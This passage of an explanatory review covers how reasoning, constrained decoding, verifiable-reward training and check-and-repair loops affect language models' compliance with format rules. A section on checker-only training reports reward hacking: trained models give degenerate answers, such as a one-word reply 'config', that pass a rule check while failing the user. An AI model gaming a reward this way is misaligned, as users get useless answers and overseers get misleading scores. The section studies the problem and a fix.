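Accuracy drops most when the model has to fill in the answer without writing out any reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a *function call*, a structured instruction to another program, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field, and 58.7% when Fan added one field for reasoning.

Very small models show the same problem under constrained decoding. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on short arithmetic, logic and tracking problems. Enforcing an answer-only schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100.0% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. With the prompt alone, 32.2% of arithmetic answers were correct, but only 3.3% of outputs were both correct and usable by software. Most of the correct answers came in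 invalid outputs, perhaps because the models had written their working outside the JSON. Across all tasks, the share of outputs that were both correct and usable fell only slightly when the schema was enforced, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

Ray's most striking result is harder to interpret. When Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries, 91.5% of the entries were correct without constrained decoding and 48.0% with it. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180 minutes. But all of the model's entries were valid without constrained decoding, so blocking invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. The grammar used to constrain the output may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or the order of fields, or the two set-ups may have differed otherwise. The result is a good reason to check the values even when an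 object is valid, but it is weak evidence that constrained decoding itself caused the errors.

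## How does training change the trade-off?

Training a model to solve hard problems often makes it worse at following format rules. Training it on the rules themselves improves its compliance, even with some kinds of rule it wasn't trained on. But a model whose only reward comes from a checking program can learn to write answers that pass the check but are of little use. Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

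### Training for mathematics and programming

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared three chat models with reasoning models that developers had built from them by *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate long reasoning traces from a stronger one. The table shows strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, in per cent.

| Original model | Score | Reasoning model built from it | Score |
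|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |

These drops are much larger than any from turning on the reasoning trace in a single model, but they don't show that reasoning caused the loss. The training traces are mostly solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and training on short solutions to the same problems might have caused equally large drops.

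Fu and colleagues created *MathIF* to test reasoning models on the kind of problem the models had trained for, and presented it at the ACL conference in 2026. It adds rules like IFEval's to 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school sums to olympiad questions. The 15 types of rule cover length, wording and language, format, and how the answer begins or ends. A third of the problems have one rule, a third two and a third three. A model might have to solve an equation without using a comma and then end with "Any other questions?".

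Fu and colleagues tested 23 open-weight reasoning models. The most compliant, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every rule on only 50.7% of the problems. The five models that solved the most problems when given no rules obeyed all the rules on 40 to 51% of the problems, while the four that solved the fewest did so on 8 to 28%. This comparison is evidence against the paper's conclusion that models that reason better often comply less.

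They also found that answers were less often both correct and compliant than only one of the two, and took this as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But the same pattern could appear if correctness and compliance were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.7% of the problems and obeyed all the rules on 17.1%. If the two were unrelated, it would do both on about 5% of the problems, solve without complying on 26%, and comply without solving on 12%.

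The trade-off is clearer when the same model goes through different kinds of training. Fu and colleagues trained some models to imitate 18,000 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They trained others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer to a mathematics problem, and others by both methods in turn. The table shows, as percentages, how often two of the models obeyed all the rules in MathIF and how accurate they were on separate mathematics benchmarks.

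| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B: rules | Qwen2.5-1.5B: maths | Qwen2.5-7B: rules | Qwen2.5-7B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Imitating traces | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Imitating traces, then reinforcement learning | 7.9 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.5 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for marking off the trace | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 24.8 |

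Training the larger model to imitate reasoning traces halved its compliance, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it by about a third. Two math-specialized versions of Qwen2.5 also lost one to two points under nearly every training method. All four models followed few rules to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the same training would affect a well-trained assistant.

The drop in performance may come partly from missing markers between the reasoning and the answer. Without them, the checking program applies the rules to the reasoning as well. When Fu and colleagues gave a small bonus for putting the reasoning between these markers, the 7B model regained most of the performance it had lost (last row of the table).

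### Longer reasoning and reminders

Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell in three models as their reasoning traces grew longer. Problem difficulty could explain this, since harder problems need longer traces, and Qwen3-32B followed all the rules on 73% of the primary-school problems but only 18% of those from AIME, a difficult competition for school students. Some of the longest traces may also have reached the output limit of 16,384 tokens before the answer began. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance on ordinary requests.

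A better test varies the length of the reasoning on the same problems. Fu and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to end its reasoning. As they increased the additions from two to eight, the model followed a steadily smaller share of the rules on the primary-school problems. This is direct evidence that extra reasoning can reduce compliance, although it comes from one very small model that had probably finished its useful reasoning before the first "Wait".

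They also gave this model more reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a different limit on the length of its responses each time.

| Response limit in training | All rules obeyed (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 39.8 |

Models with more room to reason became better at mathematics and somewhat worse at following rules. The decline in rule-following is uncertain because the best and worst compliance rates differ by only 20 problems out of 420.

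Repeating the rules at the end of the trace, just before the answer, had a larger effect. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, compliance rose from 17.1% to 21.7% while accuracy fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for Qwen3-32B but not for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0% while the share of individual rules it followed rose by less than one percentage point.

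How much accuracy a model loses when rules are added to math problems also varies with training. Adding rules lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's accuracy from 71.2% to 54.1%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 72.6% to 70.0%. Qi and colleagues found that rules can make a model fail even when a correct solution already meets them, so the loss doesn't come only from rules that interfere with the mathematics. Qwen3's training included rewards for following instructions, which may be why its larger models lose less accuracy.

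### How a checking program can train a model

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model with the same kind of program that scores IFEval. For the letter to the landlord, one round would work like this:

1. The model receives the request and writes several letters, choosing tokens partly at random so that the letters differ. If it reasons first, it writes a new trace for each letter.
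2. A program removes the traces and checks each letter against the rules.
3. Each letter earns a reward, such as one point for each rule it meets.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average responses become more likely and those in below-average responses less likely.

| Letter | At least 300 words | No commas | Closing phrase | Reward | Compared with average |
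|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 | +1 |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 | 0 |
| C | Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 | 0 |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | −1 |

The software makes the model more likely to produce letter A and the trace that came before it. If the model counted its words in that trace, it becomes more likely to count them next time, even though the program never checked the trace. The model learns nothing from the closing phrase in this round, because all four letters have it.

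If a model breaks a rule in every attempt, that rule is useless for training, so the model has to obey it at least occasionally from the start. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that models usually do. When they gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, the success rate rose by more than 20%. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more common.

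### Rules the model has not practised

A model could learn IFEval's 25 rule types without getting better at following other rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test how far the skill generalizes. IFBench combines 300 real user requests with 58 new rule types, such as using two statements for every question. For training, the researchers wrote another 29 rule types and combined them with IFEval's.

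Training Tülu 3 8B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 16 answers to each prompt raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%, but the training covered all of IFEval's rule types. On IFBench, whose rule types were not in the training, its score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. The skill therefore carries over to new rule types, although the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. The table shows its results on four categories of IFBench rules, in per cent.

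| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Models improved more when trained on prompts with up to five or six rules than on prompts with fewer rules, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. They did worse on IFEval when the numbers in their training rules fell outside the test's range, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

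Reasoning may help models apply the skill more broadly. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained three *base models*, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, using a template that encouraged them to reason before answering. The comparison is with assistants from the same or a closely related family that had similar training.

| Model family | IFEval: assistant | IFEval: base model with reasoning | IFBench: assistant | IFBench: base model with reasoning |
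|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 45.9 | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 44.6 | 46.6 |

The reasoning models scored slightly lower on the familiar rules and higher on the new ones. But they started from different weights and were allowed responses about five times as long during training, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The trained Qwen2.5 base model was also a poor assistant, solving only 15.3% of a set of school mathematics problems.

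### Which rules improve

Peng and colleagues trained on a broader mixture of rules. A program checked the rules on length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B judged those on content and style. The reward was the average of two scores, one for meeting all of the program's rules and one for meeting all of the judge's. Code is better suited than QwQ-32B to checking length, format and keywords. In a test where the worse of two answers broke one of these rules, code picked the better answer 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%.

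Peng and colleagues' training raised strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5% for an early version of Tülu 3 and from 59.9% to 75.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. Accuracy improved clearly for most categories of rule, but not for rules on language, where it was already 100%, or for rules on how an answer starts and ends. The start-and-end category covers precision constraints such as fixed closing phrases and quotation marks around the whole answer. The training data had no category for such rules, so the model got little training on them.

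This training did not seem to hurt the reasoning model's mathematics much. Its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 90.0% on school problems and fell from 35.0% to 33.6% on olympiad problems. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, also improved reasoning models' instruction following while maintaining their reasoning performance, using a reward based on the models' own internal signals. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PARIF*, trained models on 26,000 instructions in two stages, the second of which rewards consistency between the trace and the answer. Their 7B model improved by an average of 21.25% over six instruction-following tests, relative to its original scores. So the loss that Fu and colleagues measured is probably avoidable in reasoning models, and it depends heavily on what the training rewards.

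### Teaching the model to draft and check

In *Light-IF* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues attribute poor compliance to "lazy reasoning", in which a model restates the rules in its trace without testing anything against them. In their example, the model must write an article about the sounds of a city at night in exactly ten sentences, include three given words, and use "light" or "lights" as the third word of the fourth sentence.

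In its trace, the ordinary Qwen3-32B lists these rules, plans an opening and a conclusion, and includes a reminder to check the number of sentences, but it never drafts the sentences to be checked. The trained version, Light-IF-32B, writes a draft and numbers the words in the fourth sentence. The count shows that "under the neon lights" puts "neon" third, so the model rewrites the sentence as "Under neon lights are whispered stories" and checks it again.

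Wang and colleagues produced this behaviour in stages:

1. They generated 50,000 prompts with checkable rules and kept about 20,000 that a model could pass at least once in ten attempts.
2. They trained a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning. Longer responses earned more if they met enough of the rules, lost more if they did not, and received a heavy penalty at the length limit. The model began to plan and check its answers in the trace.
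3. They selected 2,000 good responses that showed this behaviour. For their strongest models, they included some from DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao.
4. They trained the original Qwen3 models to imitate these responses.
5. They used reinforcement learning again, first on easier prompts and then on harder ones. Each rule earned partial credit, such as 0.2 for an exact number of sentences and 0.02 for a fixed ending, and meeting every rule earned an extra point.

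The results in the table are percentages. The IFEval and IFBench figures are averages of several scores, and SuperCLUE is a Chinese test with complicated rules.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.7 | 28.8 | 8.1 |
| Light-IF-1.7B | 89.2 | 39.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7 | 38.4 | 23.4 |
| Light-IF-32B | 93.8 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

The IFBench gain is the most convincing because the benchmark's rules were new to the models and its prompts are in English, while the last stage of training used only Chinese prompts. The SuperCLUE gain is harder to interpret because the training prompts were based partly on more than 100 older SuperCLUE prompts.

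These results suggest that longer reasoning need not weaken compliance. During the second stage, responses mostly grew longer as compliance rose, although this doesn't show that length helped, because the reward favoured it. The extra text included drafts and checks of the rules, whereas in MathIF it was mostly mathematics. Wang and colleagues did not test the trained models with thinking off, so it is unclear how much of the gain the models would keep when answering directly.

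### When the checker is the only judge

The main objection to this kind of training is that a checking program can't measure how good an answer is. Yoon and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model. Three AI judges gave its answer to one request an average score of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That meets the rule and gets full credit on IFBench, but the judges gave it 2.00.

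Training can encourage such answers. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with thinking on and off, and Tülu 3 8B, using only the checker's reward. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10, and the rating fell in all five cases.

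In one test, a user asks what a piece of code does and says that no word may appear more than five times. The original Qwen3 model explains the code in three sentences and passes. After the training, its whole answer is "config", which also passes. Answer quality fell most for rules about individual words, where compliance also rose most and answers became much shorter. Even on prompts that a model passed both before and after training, the rating fell by 1.26 points on average.

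Some loss of quality may be acceptable when a rule is difficult. A recipe that uses no word twice will be bad, however well the model is trained. The judge also rates each response as an answer to the request without the rule, so it may mark down oddities that the rule requires. Neither point justifies "config", since the model could already follow that rule and explain the code.

Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same problem when one of their trained models answered a question about a flower shop's profits by repeating the required keywords in bold. Training also lowered Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3. When they added a second model's rating of the answers to the reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30%, compared with 44.6% without the rating. That training run was also shorter, so the rating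 may not account for the whole difference.

### A limit on unnatural answers

Yoon and colleagues' correction needs no judge. It rests on a formula for the probability of an answer y, given a request x and its rules c:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer meets the rules. The second is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without any rules. For example, "config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who just wants a piece of code explained. The checker accounts for only the first factor.

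The original model can estimate the second factor. For an answer of n tokens, Yoon and colleagues use the average log-likelihood

ℓ(y) = (1/n) × Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is each token in turn and y_<t is the answer before it. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average was −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token. After training with the checker alone, it was −5.91, or about 0.3%.

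Simply rewarding likely answers doesn't work, because repetitive text is very predictable. The method, called CALIF, therefore sets two bounds on likelihood for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes one answer with the rules and one without. The likelihood of the first answer is the lower bound, and the likelihood of the second is the upper bound.

| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
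|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Share of the rules met |
| Between the bounds | Share of the rules met, plus 0.1 if the answer meets any |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

Tests on Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off show why the method needs both bounds.

| Reward used in training | IFBench (%) | Quality (out of 10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 4.0 | 485 |
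| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.2 | 152 |
| Checker plus a bonus for likelihood, no bounds | 36.8 | 1.9 | 1,677 |
| Upper bound only | 43.0 | 2.2 | 106 |
| Lower bound only | 30.7 | 3.5 | 780 |
| Both bounds | 28.8 | 4.0 | 550 |

The model again writes very short answers that pass the check when there is no lower bound, and its answers get longer and worse when there is no upper bound.

Across all five cases, CALIF raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.6, about where it started. That gain was less than half of the gain from training with the checker alone. CALIF also improved 40 of 45 scores on the three broader tests of instruction following that Yoon and colleagues used to compare thinking modes, while training with the checker alone improved 14.

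Those 14 improvements were unevenly spread. With the checker alone, the two Qwen3 models improved on nine of 18 scores with thinking on but only three of 18 with thinking off. Planning in the trace may help a model meet a rule and still answer the question. But the thinking runs also had a higher learning rate and a response length limit four times as high, which could also explain the difference.

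IFEval and IFBench scores measure only how often a model's answers pass the checks, so a model can get the same score by answering well within the rules or by writing almost nothing. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with the highest IFBench scores tended to lose the most quality when a request included a rule. A higher score after training, or after turning thinking on, is therefore an improvement only if a separate quality rating of the same answers has not fallen. High IFEval scores need extra caution because developers can train directly on the benchmark's 25 rule types. Tülu 3, for example, scored 92.2% on IFEval but 44.6% on IFBench.

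## When should reasoning be switched on, and how else can a constraint be enforced?

If a program can check a rule, checking each answer and fixing the failures works better than predicting whether reasoning will help. Without such a check, the Qwen3 and Hunyuan results favour turning thinking on for planning constraints and off for precision constraints. Many requests, including the landlord letter, contain both kinds, so neither setting suits every rule.

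### Four remedies for chain-of-thought failures

Li and colleagues tried four ways to win back the accuracy that models lost when the prompt told them to reason step by step:

- Worked examples in the prompt, four for IFEval and three for ComplexBench. The researchers took them from typical failures and corrected the reasoning and the answer by hand.
- Self-reflection, in which the model answers once and then gets its own reasoning and answer back in a second request. It has to state whether the answer meets every constraint, and then repeat or revise it.
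- Self-selection, in which the model reads the request, replies "YES" or "NO" to whether reasoning would help, and then answers accordingly.
- A trained classifier that makes this choice for the model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately for each target model on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

The table gives IFEval scores for seven of the models, in per cent.

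| Model | Plain | Step by step | Examples | Self-reflection | Self-selection | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
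| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

Li and colleagues measure each gain against the step-by-step score, which makes the remedies look better than a comparison with the plain prompt, which leaves out the instruction to reason, would. The classifier raises Llama-3-8B's score by 10.7 points, for example, but the model scored even higher with the plain prompt. The classifier beat the plain prompt for only three models and did worse than it for ten others.

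The classifiers were right about 75 to 92% of the time in validation, but one that always answered "don't reason" might have done as well, because ties counted as "don't reason". In Senthil Kumar's on/off tests, thinking turned a failure into a pass on 5 to 13% of prompts, so always choosing "off" would have been right at least 87% of the time by the same standard.

Self-reflection is the only remedy that often beats the plain prompt. It did so for seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, but it requires a second request. It made two of the smallest models worse, probably because they are poor at judging their own answers. It also lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models on ComplexBench, whose requirements depend on one another. Part of the benefit on IFEval may come from the second pass itself, since Li and colleagues didn't try reflection on an answer written without reasoning.

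Self-selection failed on IFEval mainly because models used reasoning too often. Three Llama models scored exactly the same as with step-by-step prompting, which suggests that they nearly always answered "YES". On ComplexBench, self-selection improved on the step-by-step score for every model. But for 11 models, both self-selection and the classifier scored within one point of answering without reasoning, so they mostly just reversed the loss from step-by-step prompting.

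The effect of the worked examples is hard to judge. With them, Llama-3.1-70B scored 32.7 points lower on IFEval but 6.6 points higher on ComplexBench. A drop that large in a capable model may come from the particular examples or from the way the program extracted the answer.

Li and colleagues recommend self-reflection or a classifier for simple instructions, and self-selection or a classifier for compound ones. For most of these models, the paper's own figures support leaving "think step by step" out of requests with format rules, which takes less compute. If a second request is practical and the model is reasonably strong, it makes sense to use that request to review the answer.

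### The ceiling for choosing a mode

Based on Senthil Kumar's flip rates, always choosing correctly whether to turn on built-in thinking would raise Qwen3-8B's IFEval pass rate from 75.0% to 80.2%. With thinking off, the model passes 406 of the 541 prompts. Turning thinking on fixes 28 of the failures (5.2% of all prompts), so a perfect chooser would pass 434. The other 107 prompts fail in both modes.

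The same sum gives ceilings of 70.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, 78.6% for the 4B model, 81.3% for the 14B and 80.8% for the 32B. For the four Hunyuan models, choosing the right mode for every prompt would score roughly 9 to 12 points higher than always using the better single mode. A real classifier would achieve only part of that gain.

Most work on choosing automatically when a model should reason has goals other than meeting format constraints. *HRBench* compares ways of switching modes to save tokens without losing accuracy, using mathematics, science and programming tasks that involve no format rules. With Qwen3.5-9B, a prompt that let the model decide how much to reason averaged 47.6%, ahead of always thinking (40.9%) and never thinking (42.4%). With the 2B version, never thinking beat all three switching strategies.

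Format rules have an advantage that makes the classifier unnecessary. Because a program can check the answer, the software can try one mode and switch only if the answer fails:

1. Answer with thinking off.
2. Run the checks, and return the answer if it passes.
3. Otherwise, answer again with thinking on, and return that answer if it passes.

This reaches the full 80.2% for Qwen3-8B with at most two runs per prompt, and three-quarters of the prompts need only one. But the developer has to write a check for each rule, which is easy in an application with a fixed format and harder in an open chat, where users invent their own rules.

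The second run may help only because it is a second attempt. Peng and colleagues' models passed more IFEval prompts when given many attempts, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) covers a similar method, best-of-N, which picks from several answers to the same request. Senthil Kumar doesn't report how many failures a second answer in the same mode would fix, so switching modes may be no better than trying again in the same one.

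### Telling the model what is wrong

A fresh attempt makes no use of the failed one. In a *check-and-repair loop*, the model gets its failed answer back with a list of faults. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran such loops on 19 models. One set of 480 tasks asked for an exact length between 10 and 500 words and for a few required words or phrases. Each task went like this:

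1. The model writes a draft.
2. A program counts the words and looks for the required phrases.
3. If the draft fails, the program reports the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases.
4. The model writes a complete new version, with the earlier drafts and reports still in the conversation.
5. The loop ends when one draft meets every rule, or after eight revisions.

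The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after a given number of revisions.

| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 69.3 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
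| Qwen3-8B | 1.9 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 9.6 |

Giving the two strongest models an external word count almost solves the problem of exact length at this scale. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 2.2 revisions per task on average. Retrying without feedback would have done much worse, since nine independent attempts with a 5.2% chance of success would produce at least one success no more than 38% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives up to 16%, more than the 9.6% it reached with feedback, so that model might do better starting again each time.

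The weaker models received correct reports and didn't act on them. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues gave models fixed texts and asked for specific changes in length. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen3-8B, and half of Qwen3-8B's revisions left the word count unchanged. Skill at revising is also separate from skill at drafting. When both models revised the same Qwen3-14B drafts, Llama 3.1 8B completed 84.6% of the tasks and Qwen3-14B completed 15.8%.

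In 85% of the failed exact-length runs, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier drafts from the conversation often stopped the repetition but seldom led to success. Among stuck runs, it raised the eventual success rate from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM-4 9B. Jiang and colleagues also let 144 failed runs continue for up to 32 revisions, but only 12 succeeded. A repeated draft is therefore a good reason to stop and hand the text to a different model.

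Other rules were easier to repair. On tasks that set the number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 71.3% to 97.3%. Rules that required certain words, some in fixed positions, were harder for it, and it improved from 33.3% to 50.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached at least 99.8% on both kinds of task.

The loop tests don't show what reasoning adds, because Jiang and colleagues turned thinking off in the open-weight models that allowed it. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B would have room to work out which words to cut, so its results could be quite different.

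### Counting while the model writes

The software can also supply the count before the answer is finished. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, paused the model at the end of each sentence, counted the words so far, and inserted the total into the text for the model to read. They asked for 100 to 400 words and counted an answer as a success if it came within ten words of the target. DeepSeek-V3 rated the quality, on scales that differ between tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

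| Task | Success, no counter | Success, counter | Quality, no counter | Quality, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of government reports | 6.1% | 47.5% | 4.95 | 4.93 |
| Biographies | 8.6% | 73.7% | 3.12 | 3.14 |
| Answers to open-ended questions | 14.7% | 56.3% | 8.06 | 7.50 |

The counter did not reduce quality on the first two tasks. On open-ended questions, Xiao and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave worse answers because it prioritized the target length. Fine-tuning on texts that contained the counter's notes brought quality back to 8.07 and kept most of the gain in length control.

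Where the count goes can affect the quality of the text. When the researchers reimplemented Markergen, an earlier method that puts counts inside sentences, the quality score of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries fell from 4.81 to 3.54. Xie and Lee tested a countdown prompt that also puts counts inside sentences, one before each word, but the model writes the numbers itself, so the software doesn't have to interrupt it.

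A model that can run code can use it to count. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gave seven models a *code sandbox*, an isolated computer where they could run programs and edit files. Strong models improved by up to 14.4% on instruction following without extra training, but weaker models often did worse than without the sandbox. As with the revision loops, the tool helps only models that can act on its output.

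### Repairs without the model

A script can enforce some constraints by itself. It can put a text in capitals, delete commas, add quotation marks, cut whatever follows a required ending, or paste in an exact copy of the request. These are mostly precision constraints, so for a mixed request such as the landlord letter, it makes sense to turn thinking on to help meet the length constraint and use a script to correct the precision errors that thinking may cause.

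Other precision constraints have to be enforced by rewriting the text. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a system that repairs reasoning traces for use as training data. A script fixes capitals and commas, while GPT-5 fixes the language used, disclaimers and some JSON faults. GPT-5 finds the first character that breaks the rule, keeps everything before it and changes only what it must from there on. The system discards any trace that still fails after ten rounds.

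Even a simple automatic repair can change a text's meaning or break another constraint. Removing the comma from "No, repairs have started" reverses its meaning. Lowercasing turns "US" into "us", and capitalizing can break a web address or a password. Cutting the end of a 310-word letter to reach 300 words removes the closing phrase, and putting the phrase back makes the letter too long again. The software should therefore rerun every check after each repair and have a model rephrase any sentence whose meaning depends on its commas.

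Models can also lose content when they repair a text. Jiang and colleagues checked whether two models' successful exact-length texts had kept all their named entities, such as people and places. When this was also required for success, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell only from 88% to 85%, but Qwen3.7 Plus's fell from 43% to 31%. More than half of both models' successes failed another condition, that neighbouring sentences must not contradict each other more than before. But even the smallest rise in the contradiction score counted as a failure, and random variation would produce a rise about half the time. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure overall quality.

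### Which approach suits which rule?

The advice in the table applies when a program can check the answer. The advice on thinking is based mainly on results from small open-weight models, and turning thinking on or off probably matters less for stronger ones.

| Constraint | Approach the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| Minimum length | Thinking on; count with code and ask for more text if the answer is short |
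| Maximum length | Either mode; count with code and ask the model to shorten the answer |
| Exact length | With a strong model, report the word count and ask for revisions; otherwise, use a countdown and strip out the numbers |
| Capitals, commas, quotation marks, fixed ending | Either mode; repair with a script, and have a model rephrase where the repair would change the meaning |
| Repeating the request | Paste it in with a script |
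| Response language | Thinking off for small models; check, then ask for a rewrite |
| Required or forbidden words, number of sentences | Either mode; list the faults and ask for a revision |
| Many rules at once | Thinking on; check every rule on the same draft |
| JSON with a short answer | Thinking on, with constrained decoding applied only to the answer |
| Long prose in a required format | Write in free text first, then convert it in a second request |
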